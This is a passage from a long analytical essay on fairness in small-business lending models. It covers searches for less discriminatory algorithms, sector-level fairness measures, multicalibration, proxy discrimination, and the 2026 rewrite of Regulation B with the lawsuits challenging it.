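They also examine two excuses a lender might offer. One is that equal approval rates necessarily reduce accuracy when groups repay at different rates, but this is true only of nearly perfect models. With perfect foresight, the lender in the worked example would approve 928 firms in group A and 910 in group B. It could equalise the approval rates by refusing 18 sound firms in group A, about 1% of the firms in both groups that would repay. Real credit models make far more mistakes than that, so in principle a model could reduce the disparity without making more mistakes, though this doesn't show that anyone can find one.

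The other excuse for not searching is that it would take too long. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model can be computationally intractable, but that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently find one that comes very close.

In their experiments, they retrained a model up to 100 times and picked the version with the smallest gap in approvals. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, this reduced the gap between men and women by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 1 or less for random forests, which combine many trees. The random forests performed slightly better than before, while logistic regression performed slightly worse. On 1,000 German loans, where the gap was already small, the search did not reduce it significantly.

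The chosen model was often not the best in hindsight. With random forests on the Adult dataset, less than 40% of searches picked the version that turned out to have the smallest gap. A court that punished lenders for rejecting a better model would therefore punish some that had searched honestly.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, work out when a lender can stop. If training one more model costs c, and the lender values a one-unit reduction in disparity at b, it should stop when:

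expected reduction from one more model ≤ c / b

The lender doesn't know the expected reduction in disparity, so the paper derives an upper limit that holds with high probability and that the lender could show to a court. A regulator could also work backwards from when a lender stopped searching to infer how little the lender valued a smaller disparity.

In tests by Hays and colleagues on public data, approval gaps often varied by about 20 percentage points between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. Training a model cost about $0.00004. But each experiment used only 3,000 records, and they expect models trained on a large lender's data to vary less and cost more.

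Retraining would not have helped the lender in the worked example, because with business type as the only input, every version of the model gives the same two default rates and the same decisions. The improvement came from adding data on bank balances. A lender could train many models without considering that data and truthfully report that none was less discriminatory.

Lenders also differ in how much performance they will give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that some financial institutions accept a model within one or two percentage points of the original, while others accept one that still beats an earlier version of their system. Courts in employment cases have asked for "equally effective" alternatives, while the federal employment agency has suggested "comparably effective" ones, according to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024).

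Some lenders reject any alternative model that performs even slightly worse than their own. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) draws on 35 interviews with people who work in or around fair lending. One interviewee said that many institutions want "a credible performance" of a search that will satisfy the regulator, which is different from wanting to find a better model. A rule against any loss makes this easy, because the lender can reject an alternative over a difference smaller than the one between two training runs of its own model.

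### Prices that don't match the risk

A lender's prices can also differ between groups, and the remedy may hurt the group it was meant to help. Coots and colleagues audited 79,251 personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. They reasoned that if the platform had priced risk correctly, loans to every group should have been about equally profitable. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%.

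Black borrowers and men had therefore paid too little for their risk, and women too much. To find out why, Coots and colleagues built their own model from the platform's inputs, since the platform withheld its risk score. Without race or sex, the model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and overestimated women's. Adding race and sex corrected the errors, although the AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. The change would also have cut approvals for Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raised them for women by 1.5 points. US law doesn't allow a lender to use a model that includes race and sex.

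These were personal loans from one platform, and the researchers estimated race from names and addresses. The audit also covers only the pricing of approved loans, not refusals. The finding about women is the most suggestive for business type. If women default less often than men in the same trade, a penalty based on the trade's overall record charges women for men's higher risk, and women in trades with many male owners would be overcharged the most.

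But a comparison of profits, like Becker's outcome test, shows no problem with the sector rule in the worked example if both groups pay the same prices, even though the reserves rule would approve 100 more of group B's firms.

### The disparate-treatment objection

To find the least discriminatory of several models, a lender has to compare how many people from each group the models approve and choose on that basis. Critics object that this is itself disparate treatment, since a refused applicant whom another model would have approved lost the loan partly because of the other applicants' racial make-up. The objection became stronger in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-based university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* and added that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

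*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* cites legal scholars with differing views on taking race into account in a model. Sandra Mayson notes that using race in a model may be intentional discrimination. Jason Bent thinks that correcting a model with race in mind needs the same legal justification as affirmative action. Pauline Kim replies that some corrections are not discrimination and so need no special justification.

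A lender that chooses a model this way still judges every applicant by the same formula, without knowing their race, whereas Harvard gave individual applicants credit for theirs. This difference only partly answers the objection, because a neutral formula doesn't excuse a racial motive. The article points out that a university may not pick neutral criteria in order to keep East Asian students out.

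A better reply is that nobody has a right to one particular model. If two models are equally accurate and differ only in a random starting number, an applicant whom only the first would approve has no stronger claim than one whom only the second would approve. The lender also chooses its model before anyone applies, whereas in the New Haven firefighters' case the city threw out an exam that candidates had already taken.

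Defenders can also say that disparate-impact law requires the comparison, since nobody can identify a less discriminatory alternative without measuring discrimination. That argument was stronger before federal agencies stopped applying disparate impact to credit. Gillis and colleagues note that lending cases rarely reach the question of alternatives, so courts offer little guidance.

Replacing business type with cash reserves probably carries little legal risk, because the lender has a good reason unrelated to race. The 80 firms in group A and 50 in group B that lose their loans under the reserves rule all have a 15% chance of default. Choosing between equally good models by their approval gaps is probably riskier, and accepting a lower profit to close a gap is riskier still.

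Training a model on applicants' race is the hardest approach to defend. Lam argues that it is lawful if the lender then scores everyone as though they were white, because everyone gets the same treatment. Bartlett and colleagues' reading of the firefighters' case would forbid even that. A cautious lender would test firm-level data first and record how much the data improves predictions before anyone looks at the results by race.

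## Fairness measures when the groups are business sectors

The usual fairness measures compare protected groups, but their formulas work for any grouping of applicants. A lender knows every applicant's business type, so it can calculate the same measures for sectors without estimating anyone's race. It is harder to decide whether a gap between two sectors is unfair.

### Three measures applied to sectors

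Most of the debate concerns three measures. *Statistical parity* requires equal approval rates across sectors. *Separation* requires equal error rates across sectors, both among the firms that would repay and among those that would default. Hurlin and colleagues' tests cover both of these. *Calibration within groups* requires that in each sector, firms with a predicted default rate of v default at the rate v. For example, if a calibrated model gives a group of truckers and a group of dentists a score of 12%, then 12% of the firms in each group will default.

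The table applies them to the worked example of personal and professional services, under the lender's original rule, which used business type, and its later rule, which used cash reserves.

| | Business type rule: personal | Business type rule: professional | Reserves rule: personal | Reserves rule: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0% | 100% | 30% | 90% |
| Approved, among firms that would repay | 0% | 100% | 32% | 91% |
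| Approved, among firms that would default | 0% | 100% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Average predicted default rate | 12% | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Actual default rate | 12% | 6% | 12% | 6% |

Both rules fail the first two measures by a wide margin but satisfy calibration. The business type rule satisfies it automatically because each firm's score is its sector's default rate. Similarly, in standard logistic regression with a column for each sector, the average prediction for each sector equals that sector's default rate in the training loans.

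A model that ignores business type is not guaranteed to be calibrated within each sector. If the lender knew nothing about its applicants and scored them all at 8.1%, the score would be too low for personal services and too high for professional services. Requiring calibration by sector can therefore lead a lender to use business type, or to collect the data that explain why the sectors differ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the debate to COMPAS, software that many US states and localities use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that when groups' underlying rates differ, an imperfect model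 normally can't both make errors at equal rates across groups and give scores that mean the same thing for each group. Sectors' rates differ widely, as the SBA's figures for dentists and truckers show, so a lender serving both should expect to fail at least one of these measures.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) argues that unequal error rates need not be unfair. In its example, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, as forecast. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's, though they were just as sunny. But nobody could have told in advance which days would be sunny.

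A lender could say the same about truckers who turn out to repay. The excuse fails if the lender could have identified them beforehand. In the worked example, 210 of the personal-service firms had adequate reserves, and their bank statements would have shown it.

### Why equal approval rates don't carry over

Race doesn't make anyone default, and past discrimination often helps to explain why racial groups' repayment records differ. A gap in approvals between racial groups is therefore a good reason to investigate. But the kind of work a business does can cause it to default, so a gap between sectors may only show that the lender has taken that risk into account.

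Closing the gap could also be unfair to other applicants. Under the reserves rule, the lender approves 1,380 firms, or 69% of the total. To approve 69% in each sector, it would have to accept 273 personal-service firms with low reserves and refuse 273 professional-service firms with adequate ones. The default rate among approved firms would rise from 5.0% to 7.0%, and profit would fall from 690 to 417. The 273 professional-service firms each have a 5% chance of default, and the lender would refuse them only because their sector had so many sound applicants.

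Owners can also, in principle, change their sector but not their race. Someone still choosing a trade can take expensive credit as a warning that the trade is risky. This argument is weaker for established owners, since a trucker who is still paying off a truck can't easily switch to another sector.

The 80% rule also works badly with so many categories. Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants regardless of trade. A sector with ten applicants then has about a 15% chance of getting five or fewer approvals, an approval rate of 50% or less, which is below 80% of the overall rate. Across a thousand six-digit codes, a lender that treated every trade alike could seem to discriminate against dozens of them.

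### Two audits that can disagree

A large gap in approvals is more suspicious when the sectors are equally risky. Suppose 1,000 florists and 1,000 pet groomers apply for loans. Both trades have a default rate of 4%, and Black owners run 20% of the firms in each. The lender's model approves 80% of the florists and 40% of the groomers, perhaps because the few groomers in its training data happened to default unusually often. Owners' race makes no difference within either trade.

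Black owners: (200 × 0.80 + 200 × 0.40) / 400 = 60%

Other owners: (800 × 0.80 + 800 × 0.40) / 1,600 = 60%

The model rejects 400 more groomers than florists for no good reason, but a protected-group audit finds no disparity because the adverse impact ratio by race is 1.0.

Checking calibration by sector would reveal the mistake. If the cutoff is 10%, the 60% of groomers that the model refuses all have scores above 10%. The average score for groomers is therefore more than 0.60 × 10% = 6%, while their default rate is 4%. To confirm this, the lender would need to know how some of the refused groomers would have repaid.

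The lender in the worked example has the opposite result:

| | Florists and pet groomers | Personal and professional services |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio between protected groups | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| Scores calibrated in each sector | No | Yes |

A lender that wants to find both problems has to run both audits.

Published audits by sector are rare. The closest, *Measuring Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Chen, Giudici and colleagues, 2023), instead tests whether each financial input contributes equally to a model's accuracy in every sector. The study covered about 20,000 small and medium-sized firms in four European countries and merged 21 sectors into eleven. Its model predicted whether a firm's credit rating was strong, normal or vulnerable. Debt relative to equity, for instance, contributed about 30% overall and between 28% and 33% in each sector.

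The study found no statistically significant unfairness, but with only eleven sectors to compare, the test can detect only very large differences. Even the gap in the contribution of total assets, 18% in real estate compared with 11% overall, was not significant. A model could also use the same inputs in every sector and still score one sector too harshly. Because the study's model predicts ratings instead of defaults, it would reproduce any bias the rating agency had against a sector.

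*The Cohort Shapley value to measure fairness* (2023) reports that UK start-ups, very small firms and firms led by women face discrimination in financing. Only the last group is defined by a protected characteristic. A lender could defend a financing gap for start-ups by showing that they default more often, but UK law would not let it refuse women for the same reason.

### Which groups deserve protection

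The groomers have been treated badly, but it isn't obvious that they have suffered discrimination. Business type is not a protected characteristic under ECOA, although recent US policy opposes banks refusing lawful industries, whoever owns the firms. Whether business type should be protected depends on why the law protects some groups and not others. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) reviews the main explanations.

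One justification for protecting a group is immutability, the idea that people shouldn't lose out because of a trait they didn't choose and can't change. Owners choose their trade, so this gives little reason to protect sectors. The law does protect some choices, such as religion and pregnancy, because it would be unreasonable to expect people to give them up. A family that has run a bakery for three generations might feel the same about baking, but many owners would change trades for a better income. The law also doesn't protect every fixed trait. Wachter cites the legal scholar Patrick Shin, who gives mathematical ability as an example of a trait people can't change but employers may consider.

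Other scholars emphasise historical subordination and argue that the law protects groups that have suffered serious and lasting disadvantage, usually in several areas of life. Being a trucker may make it harder to get a loan, but it doesn't make it harder to rent a flat. A few stigmatised trades come closer to qualifying. The legal scholar Iyiola Solanke proposes checking, among other things, whether a label has a long history, whether people use it as a stereotype, and whether it blocks access to important resources. Pawnbrokers might meet some of these criteria, but florists would meet almost none.

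The groomers' best argument is that the model's decision is arbitrary, but private firms have no general duty to decide rationally. Even a decision based on a relevant factor can be unlawful. For example, an employer may not refuse to hire a woman because she might become pregnant, even if a pregnancy would affect its profits.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary refusal is not in itself a moral problem, but can become one when every lender makes the same mistake and the applicant cannot get credit anywhere (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Suppose five lenders each refuse 60% of groomers. If their decisions are independent, 7.8% of groomers (0.60⁵) are refused by all five. If they all use the same model, the figure is 60%. Lenders that estimate sector risk from the same public SBA records could end up refusing nearly the same groomers.

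Wachter thinks these accounts don't cover many of the groups that software creates or uses. Some of these groups have familiar names, such as dog owners or video gamers, while others have no name, such as people who click around a website in a similar way. A NAICS sector resembles the named groups, and a machine-made cluster that separates "AC Repair & Service" from "A/C Repair & Replacement" is more like the unnamed ones.

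EU law is unlikely to protect such groups. According to Wachter, the EU's Court of Justice has refused to add obesity or chronic illness to the list of protected characteristics. It has even refused to recognise a combined category of age and sexual orientation, though both are already on the list.

Wachter argues that these groups deserve protection anyway, because their members suffer the same harm: they lose access to loans, jobs and other important goods for reasons outside their control. A trait can be *artificially immutable* if people could change it in theory but not in practice. Wachter gives five causes:

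- People don't know that the model uses the trait.
- They get only vague information about how it counts.
- The criteria keep changing.
- The data come from involuntary or invisible behaviour, such as eye movements.
- Society has no concept of the group.

A published surcharge for trucking firms has few of these features, because owners can see it and plan for it. The furniture repairer whom a lender has coded as a furniture shop is worse off, because he can't correct a code he has never seen. Wachter adds that disclosure isn't enough if people still can't do anything about the criterion.

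Taken literally, a rule that lenders may consider only what applicants control would exclude a lot of ordinary credit data, such as a firm's age and the state of the economy. Wachter accepts that some uses of traits outside an applicant's control may be justified, and suggests a "right to reasonable inferences" to help decide which. A lender would have to show in advance that its data are acceptable, relevant and accurate. This would help the groomers without anyone having to decide whether they are a protected group, much as New York's insurance rule helps cleaners.

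### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also want to protect people outside the usual groups, but by statistical means. They point out that a lender can calibrate scores for a group by giving every member the group's average score, which hurts the members who are better risks. The business type rule hurts personal-service firms with adequate reserves in the same way.

Their alternative, *multicalibration*, requires a model to be calibrated for every group S in a large collection C, within a tolerance α:

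|v − default rate of the members of S with score v| ≤ α

The groups can overlap and don't have to involve protected characteristics. C could contain every group the lender can define with four facts from the application, such as trucking firms in Ohio that are less than two years old and have no collateral.

To train such a model, an algorithm looks for a group and a score where the predictions are wrong by more than α. It shifts those predictions towards the recorded default rate and searches again, until it finds no more errors. If the lender in the worked example has data on reserves and sets a tolerance below one percentage point, four corrections are enough:

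| Group | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Personal services, adequate reserves | 12% | 5% |
| Personal services, low reserves | 12% | 15% |
| Professional services, adequate reserves | 6% | 5% |
| Professional services, low reserves | 6% | 15% |

Multicalibration loses almost no accuracy, because large corrections make the predictions more accurate. But it doesn't equalise approvals. The new scores lead to the same decisions as the reserves rule, with an adverse impact ratio of 0.769.

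The philosopher Lily Hu objects to treating calibration as proof that a score means the same thing for everyone. A score that is calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white applicants, will be miscalibrated for some other group unless the model is perfect. Multicalibration reduces this problem but covers only groups that the lender's data can identify. If the lender has no data on reserves, it can't identify the financially sound hairdressers, and its original rule passes the multicalibration test.

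Multicalibration also does not address unfairness in the loan data, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example, overcharging Mexican-born owners raised one sector's default rate to 7.0%. A score of 7.0% for that sector is correctly calibrated, but it passes on the effect of the overcharging.

Small sectors are the main practical difficulty. The number of past loans that guarantees success for their algorithm grows in proportion to:

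log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

Here γ is the smallest group's share of all applicants. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the number of loans required, but reducing γ from 10% to 0.1%, roughly the average share of a six-digit sector, multiplies it by 1,000. This number is a worst-case guarantee, and a lender might manage with far fewer loans. Still, estimating a default rate of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 loans, and many sectors have only a few dozen.

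Weighting each group's error by the group's size can hide errors in small sectors. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses this measure and proves that, when the number of groups grows as the tolerance shrinks, halving the tolerance takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. With this weighting, a sector with 0.1% of applicants can never have an error above 0.001, so a lender with a tolerance of 0.01 would pass however wrong its scores for that sector were.

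Setting data aside for a separate correction step may not be worthwhile. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which standard calibration methods produced better multicalibration on some tasks than splitting the data this way. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that a correction step generally helped, though an ordinary model sometimes had little error to correct. A lender with few loans per sector could reasonably start with standard calibration, then check the results for its broad sectors and its largest narrow ones.

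### When one group owns nearly all of a sector

Sometimes almost all the owners in a sector share a religion or national origin. Industry codes are usually too broad to show this, but a written description such as "kosher butcher" can reveal it, and so can a combination of sector and district.

In the invented city, immigrants from one country own 18 of the 20 salons in the eastern district and 82 other firms. Suppose a lender refuses all 20 salons and approves 70% of all other firms, whoever owns them:

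Immigrant owners: 82 × 0.70 / 100 = 57.4%

Other owners: 898 × 0.70 / 900 = 69.8%

Adverse impact ratio: 57.4% / 69.8% = 0.82

The lender passes the 80% rule because most of the immigrants run other kinds of business. An audit by sector would reveal the refusals immediately, but 20 firms are too few to show whether their repayment record justifies refusing them.

Wachter's new theory isn't needed if the salons count as a proxy for national origin, because existing law covers proxies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several accounts of what makes a variable a proxy, and they differ on whether a case like this qualifies.

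If a proxy is a variable that closely matches the protected group, whether salon ownership counts as one depends on the direction of the match. Nearly all the salons belong to the immigrants, but only 18 of the immigrants' 100 firms are salons. The encyclopedia's example, a hiring model that marks down graduates of five women's colleges, has the same pattern, since nearly all of those graduates are women but most women studied elsewhere. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to treat a preference for veterans as sex discrimination, although almost all veterans were men. One reason was that the non-veterans who lost out included both men and women. The salon owners have a stronger case on this point, because nearly all the people who lose out are from one country.

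Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the salons' business type is a proxy only if it predicts default because of the owners' national origin. By the same test, the kosher butcher's business type isn't a proxy for religion if the shop's higher risk comes from the cost of religious supervision, even though the owner can't cut that cost without giving up the religious practice.

Hellman looks instead at why the variable picks out the people it does. ZIP code can be a proxy for race because housing discrimination helped determine where people live. Similarly, if these immigrants opened salons because other employers wouldn't hire them, the sector would count as a proxy even if it predicted default for a legitimate reason.

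The most demanding account requires the lender to have chosen the variable in order to exclude the group. The Court in *Feeney* found no evidence of such a purpose. A model that singled out the salons without anyone directing it to would be hard to challenge under this account, at least until someone at the lender noticed the pattern and decided to keep it.

With only 20 salons involved, the lender can read each firm's accounts and base its decisions on them, without first settling which explanation is right.

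## Which applicants the law protects in 2026

In 2025 and 2026, US federal agencies stopped treating unequal effects as grounds for calling a neutral lending rule discriminatory. That removed the main federal argument for owners like those in group B of the worked example, whose lender refuses hair salons without asking who owns them. Over the same period, the government began to object when banks turn away lawful industries they dislike. This policy may help gun dealers and oil drillers, who need not share a race, sex or religion, but it is less clear whether it helps truckers.

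### The rewritten Regulation B

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April, ended the effects test that Regulation B had contained since 1977. Under the new text, in force since 21 July, ECOA does not provide for the test. The CFPB also deleted a warning that borrowers could use the test to challenge neutral factors in credit-scoring systems, and business type is one of those factors.

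The change follows an April 2025 executive order that, as NCLC notes, directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it without changes.

Intentional discrimination, including discrimination by proxy, is still illegal. The new commentary covers neutral criteria that stand in for a protected characteristic if the lender "designed or applied" them intending to help or harm people on that basis. *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), a June opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies, takes the same view. It compares such a lender to an employer who targets workers with a certain pension status because the employer assumes they are older.

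Suppose a bank refuses every beauty salon in the invented city's eastern district. If a manager chose the rule to exclude immigrants, it is illegal. If a model learned it from repayment data, ECOA as the CFPB now reads it does not forbid the rule, even if 20 salons are too small a sample to justify it. The case is harder if a manager notices who owns the salons and leaves the model alone. Keeping the rule because it excludes immigrants would be unlawful, since the commentary covers how a lender applies a criterion as well as why it designed one, but keeping it because a new model would be expensive would probably be lawful.

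The new rule also does not cover the overcharged Mexican-born owners in the earlier example. Their sector was a proxy by Prince and Schwarcz's definition, but nobody at the lender intended it to be one.

A language model that gives a lower score to a "Vietnamese nail salon" is harder to classify. The word "Vietnamese" isn't neutral, so a court might find that the lender had used national origin directly. However, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that a protected characteristic must be "a conscious factor in the creditor's decision". Taken literally, that could excuse a lender who didn't know the word affected the score.

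The same rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special programmes meant to widen access to credit. A bank could presumably still offer a programme for hair salons or passenger transport firms. But if it chose passenger transport because Black owners are unusually common there, it would be using business type as an intentional proxy for race, which the new commentary seems to forbid even when the aim is to widen access to credit.

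### The argument from the text

The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. In its 2015 housing case, the Court said a law allows such claims when its wording covers the results of an action as well as the motive behind it, and when this reading fits the law's purpose. The CFPB bases its argument on this test, comparing ECOA's wording with that of other laws.

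| Law | Key wording | Disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Act, employment | "otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee" | Allowed |
| Fair Housing Act, section 804(a) | "otherwise make unavailable or deny, a dwelling" | Allowed |
| Fair Housing Act, section 805(a) | "discriminate against any person" in housing-related transactions "because of" race and other traits | Allowed |
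| Age discrimination law, section 4(a)(1) | "refuse to hire" someone "because of such individual's age" | Not allowed |
| ECOA, section 701(a) | "discriminate against any applicant" "on the basis of" race and other traits | Undecided |

The first two laws refer to what happens to the worker or the tenant, but the CFPB reads ECOA as referring only to what the lender does and why, which would make it similar to the age discrimination clause.

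The third row is the hardest for the CFPB to explain. Section 805(a) covers home loans and is worded much like ECOA, and the Supreme Court held that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this part of its decision. The Court cited only a 1979 case about a school funding law. That law had a clause about effects followed by a clause about discrimination, and the Court had applied the same standard to both. On this reading, section 805(a) takes its meaning from section 804(a), and ECOA has no neighbouring clause that could give it the same meaning.

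The CFPB also compares the exceptions in the two laws. The Fair Housing Act lets property appraisers consider factors other than race and the other protected traits. That exception would be pointless if the Act covered only intentional discrimination, because an appraiser who considers the quality of local schools isn't acting on race. ECOA's exceptions instead allow practices such as asking about marital status for certain purposes or using age in a statistically sound scoring system. These practices could otherwise be disparate treatment, so the exceptions make sense even if ECOA covers only disparate treatment.

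This is a reasonable way to reconcile the cases, but the Supreme Court did not state the reasoning that the CFPB attributes to it. Even the Office of Legal Counsel writes only that the Court "appeared to reason" this way.

### The opponents' reply

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights organisation, sued the CFPB in May. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that "on the basis of" refers to effects. The Supreme Court used those words in *Griggs*, three years before Congress passed ECOA, to describe barriers that employers had not necessarily intended to be discriminatory. The CFPB answers that the Court in *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, so the choice of phrase proves little.

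Other opponents point to ECOA's punitive damages clause, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. That requirement would be odd if every violation were intentional. The CFPB suggests that the clause distinguishes degrees of intent, such as purpose and recklessness. This is possible, but the opponents' reading seems more natural.

The best evidence that the law covers disparate impact is the 1976 Senate committee report, which said courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB gives the statute's text more weight than a committee's report. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that Congress wrote the ban on discrimination two years before the report, and that the 1976 law only added more groups to it.

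That objection is weaker for race and national origin than for sex. The 1974 Act covered only sex and marital status, so the report accompanied the 1976 law that first extended ECOA to racial discrimination. The CFPB's history also describes Congress as re-enacting the statute "in its entirety" that year. Neither point would persuade a judge who gives committee reports little weight.

The rest of the history is less decisive. Opponents cite a definition of "discriminate" that Congress dropped from a draft in 1974 and that would have suggested a need for intent. The Office of Legal Counsel cites a broader definition dropped that year, about "arbitrary action". The Alliance also notes that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. But legislators reject bills for many reasons, and the CFPB doubts that later inaction reveals much about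 an older law.

The CFPB and the Office of Legal Counsel disagree about what the appeals courts have decided. The CFPB counts two courts that accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA and two that assumed the claims were available without deciding. The Office of Legal Counsel counts one that accepted them and three that assumed they were available, and argues that the 1982 decision that accepted them was about a different question. In 2018 the same office informally advised the CFPB that it could reasonably read ECOA to allow the claims. At the time, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024, and the office now asks which reading is best.

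The two sides also disagree about how disparate-impact law affects lenders. The CFPB worries that lenders will consider applicants' race to avoid unequal results, which is discrimination that ECOA forbids. The National Fair Housing Alliance replies that the CFPB gave no example of this from the past fifty years. It adds that credit isn't zero-sum, so removing an unjustified barrier helps all borrowers.

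The worked example gives each side some support. Replacing business type with cash reserves lets the lender make 80 more loans in total without needing to know anyone's race, but 130 firms with low reserves no longer get loans. The CFPB's worry applies better to a lender that trains many models and picks one by comparing approval rates between racial groups.

### The lawsuits

The Alliance sued in the federal district court in Washington, together with Rise Economy, a California non-profit, and BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that help lenders test for discrimination. The firms say they have already lost work because of the rule. The plaintiffs dispute the CFPB's reading of ECOA. They also argue that the agency ignored evidence and that its acting director, Russell Vought, holds the post unlawfully.

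The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, so the rule is in force. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), both sides have agreed to seek a decision without a trial, and the last written argument is due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the loser to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court, and thinks the conservative majority there may well side with the CFPB.

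The civil-rights group National Urban League and an association of community development organisations filed a separate case in Massachusetts on 29 October. It is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the suit challenges the end of disparate-impact liability and the limits on special credit programmes. The suit also challenges the rule's narrower ban on discouraging people from applying for credit.

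The ban on discouraging people from applying now covers only words and images, so a bank's choice of where to open branches or advertise can no longer violate it. This matters for small firms because the CFPB's matched-pair tests found that bankers gave Black testers less encouragement to apply. A banker still breaks the rule by telling an owner that the bank doesn't lend to people of her religion, but telling her that it doesn't lend to trucking firms has never broken the rule, unless the trade was a pretext for excluding a protected group.

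A victory for either group of plaintiffs could restore the old text of Regulation B, but a hair salon owner could still lose a disparate-impact case, because courts no longer have to accept an agency's interpretation of the law. For the same reason, an owner can still sue a lender under ECOA and argue that the CFPB is wrong, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains. She would have to pay for the case herself, without help from a federal regulator.

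The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many lenders that aren't banks, asked for the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion. By 7 August it had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). Online lenders, which rely heavily on automated models, therefore face less federal scrutiny of unequal results.

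### State law

The CFPB's rule doesn't change state law. Greenberg Traurig names New York and Illinois as states whose courts and agencies have allowed disparate-impact claims in credit. On the day the CFPB published the rule, New York's financial regulator wrote to lenders to remind them that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful. New York's statute covers "any form of credit", which seems broad enough to include a business loan.

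If the lender in the worked example operated in New York, an owner from group B could still ask it to justify its rule and propose bank statements as a less discriminatory alternative. In a state without such a law, the same owner would have to persuade a federal court to reject the CFPB's reading, or prove that the lender meant to discriminate.

Massachusetts used its own powers to reach the settlement with Earnest over school default rates. That case concerned student loans, so it doesn't show how far the state would use those powers over business loans. California's supreme court held in 1991 that the Unruh Act, the main state law against discrimination by businesses, requires proof of intentional discrimination. That case concerned a landlord's minimum-income rule, which is similar to a neutral lending standard.

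The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If a court accepted that argument, lenders could use it against other states' rules, including those that cover business loans.

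Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own results, since state law may still make them responsible for those results. The CFPB declined, explaining that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over state laws. A cautious lender might now avoid checking its results by race, and so never find out that its treatment of a sector excludes one group without good reason.

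State officials will also have limited data. The federal rule on collecting lending data now applies only to lenders that make at least 1,000 small-business loans a year, up from 100, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*.

### Housing law

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision stands. But the Act rarely helps business borrowers, since it covers homes and transactions connected with them. It does not cover a trucker's loan for a second truck or a hairdresser's loan to refit a shop.

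Owners who pledge their homes are an exception, because the Act covers loans secured on residential property, whatever the money is for. A hairdresser who borrows against her house to refit her shop could therefore have a claim that she would lack if she had pledged the shop's equipment instead. The Act also covers loans to build or repair housing. It does not help an owner who rents a flat and has no home to pledge, and who may well have fewer other assets too.

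### Debanking

"Debanking" means denying lawful customers financial services or withdrawing them, usually because of the customers' politics, their religion or the reputation of their trade. President Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, made it federal policy to oppose debanking. Under the order, banks must base their decisions solely on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses".

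The order's definition of debanking covers loans as well as accounts, and worse terms as well as refusals. It applies when a bank acts because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons". The order told the Small Business Administration to have its lenders find and reinstate customers they had wrongly turned away. It also told regulators to look for banks that had refused people because of their religion and, if necessary, refer them to the Attorney General under ECOA. Regulators can't use ECOA this way when a bank refuses customers because of their industry. The order gives instructions to agencies and doesn't let customers sue.

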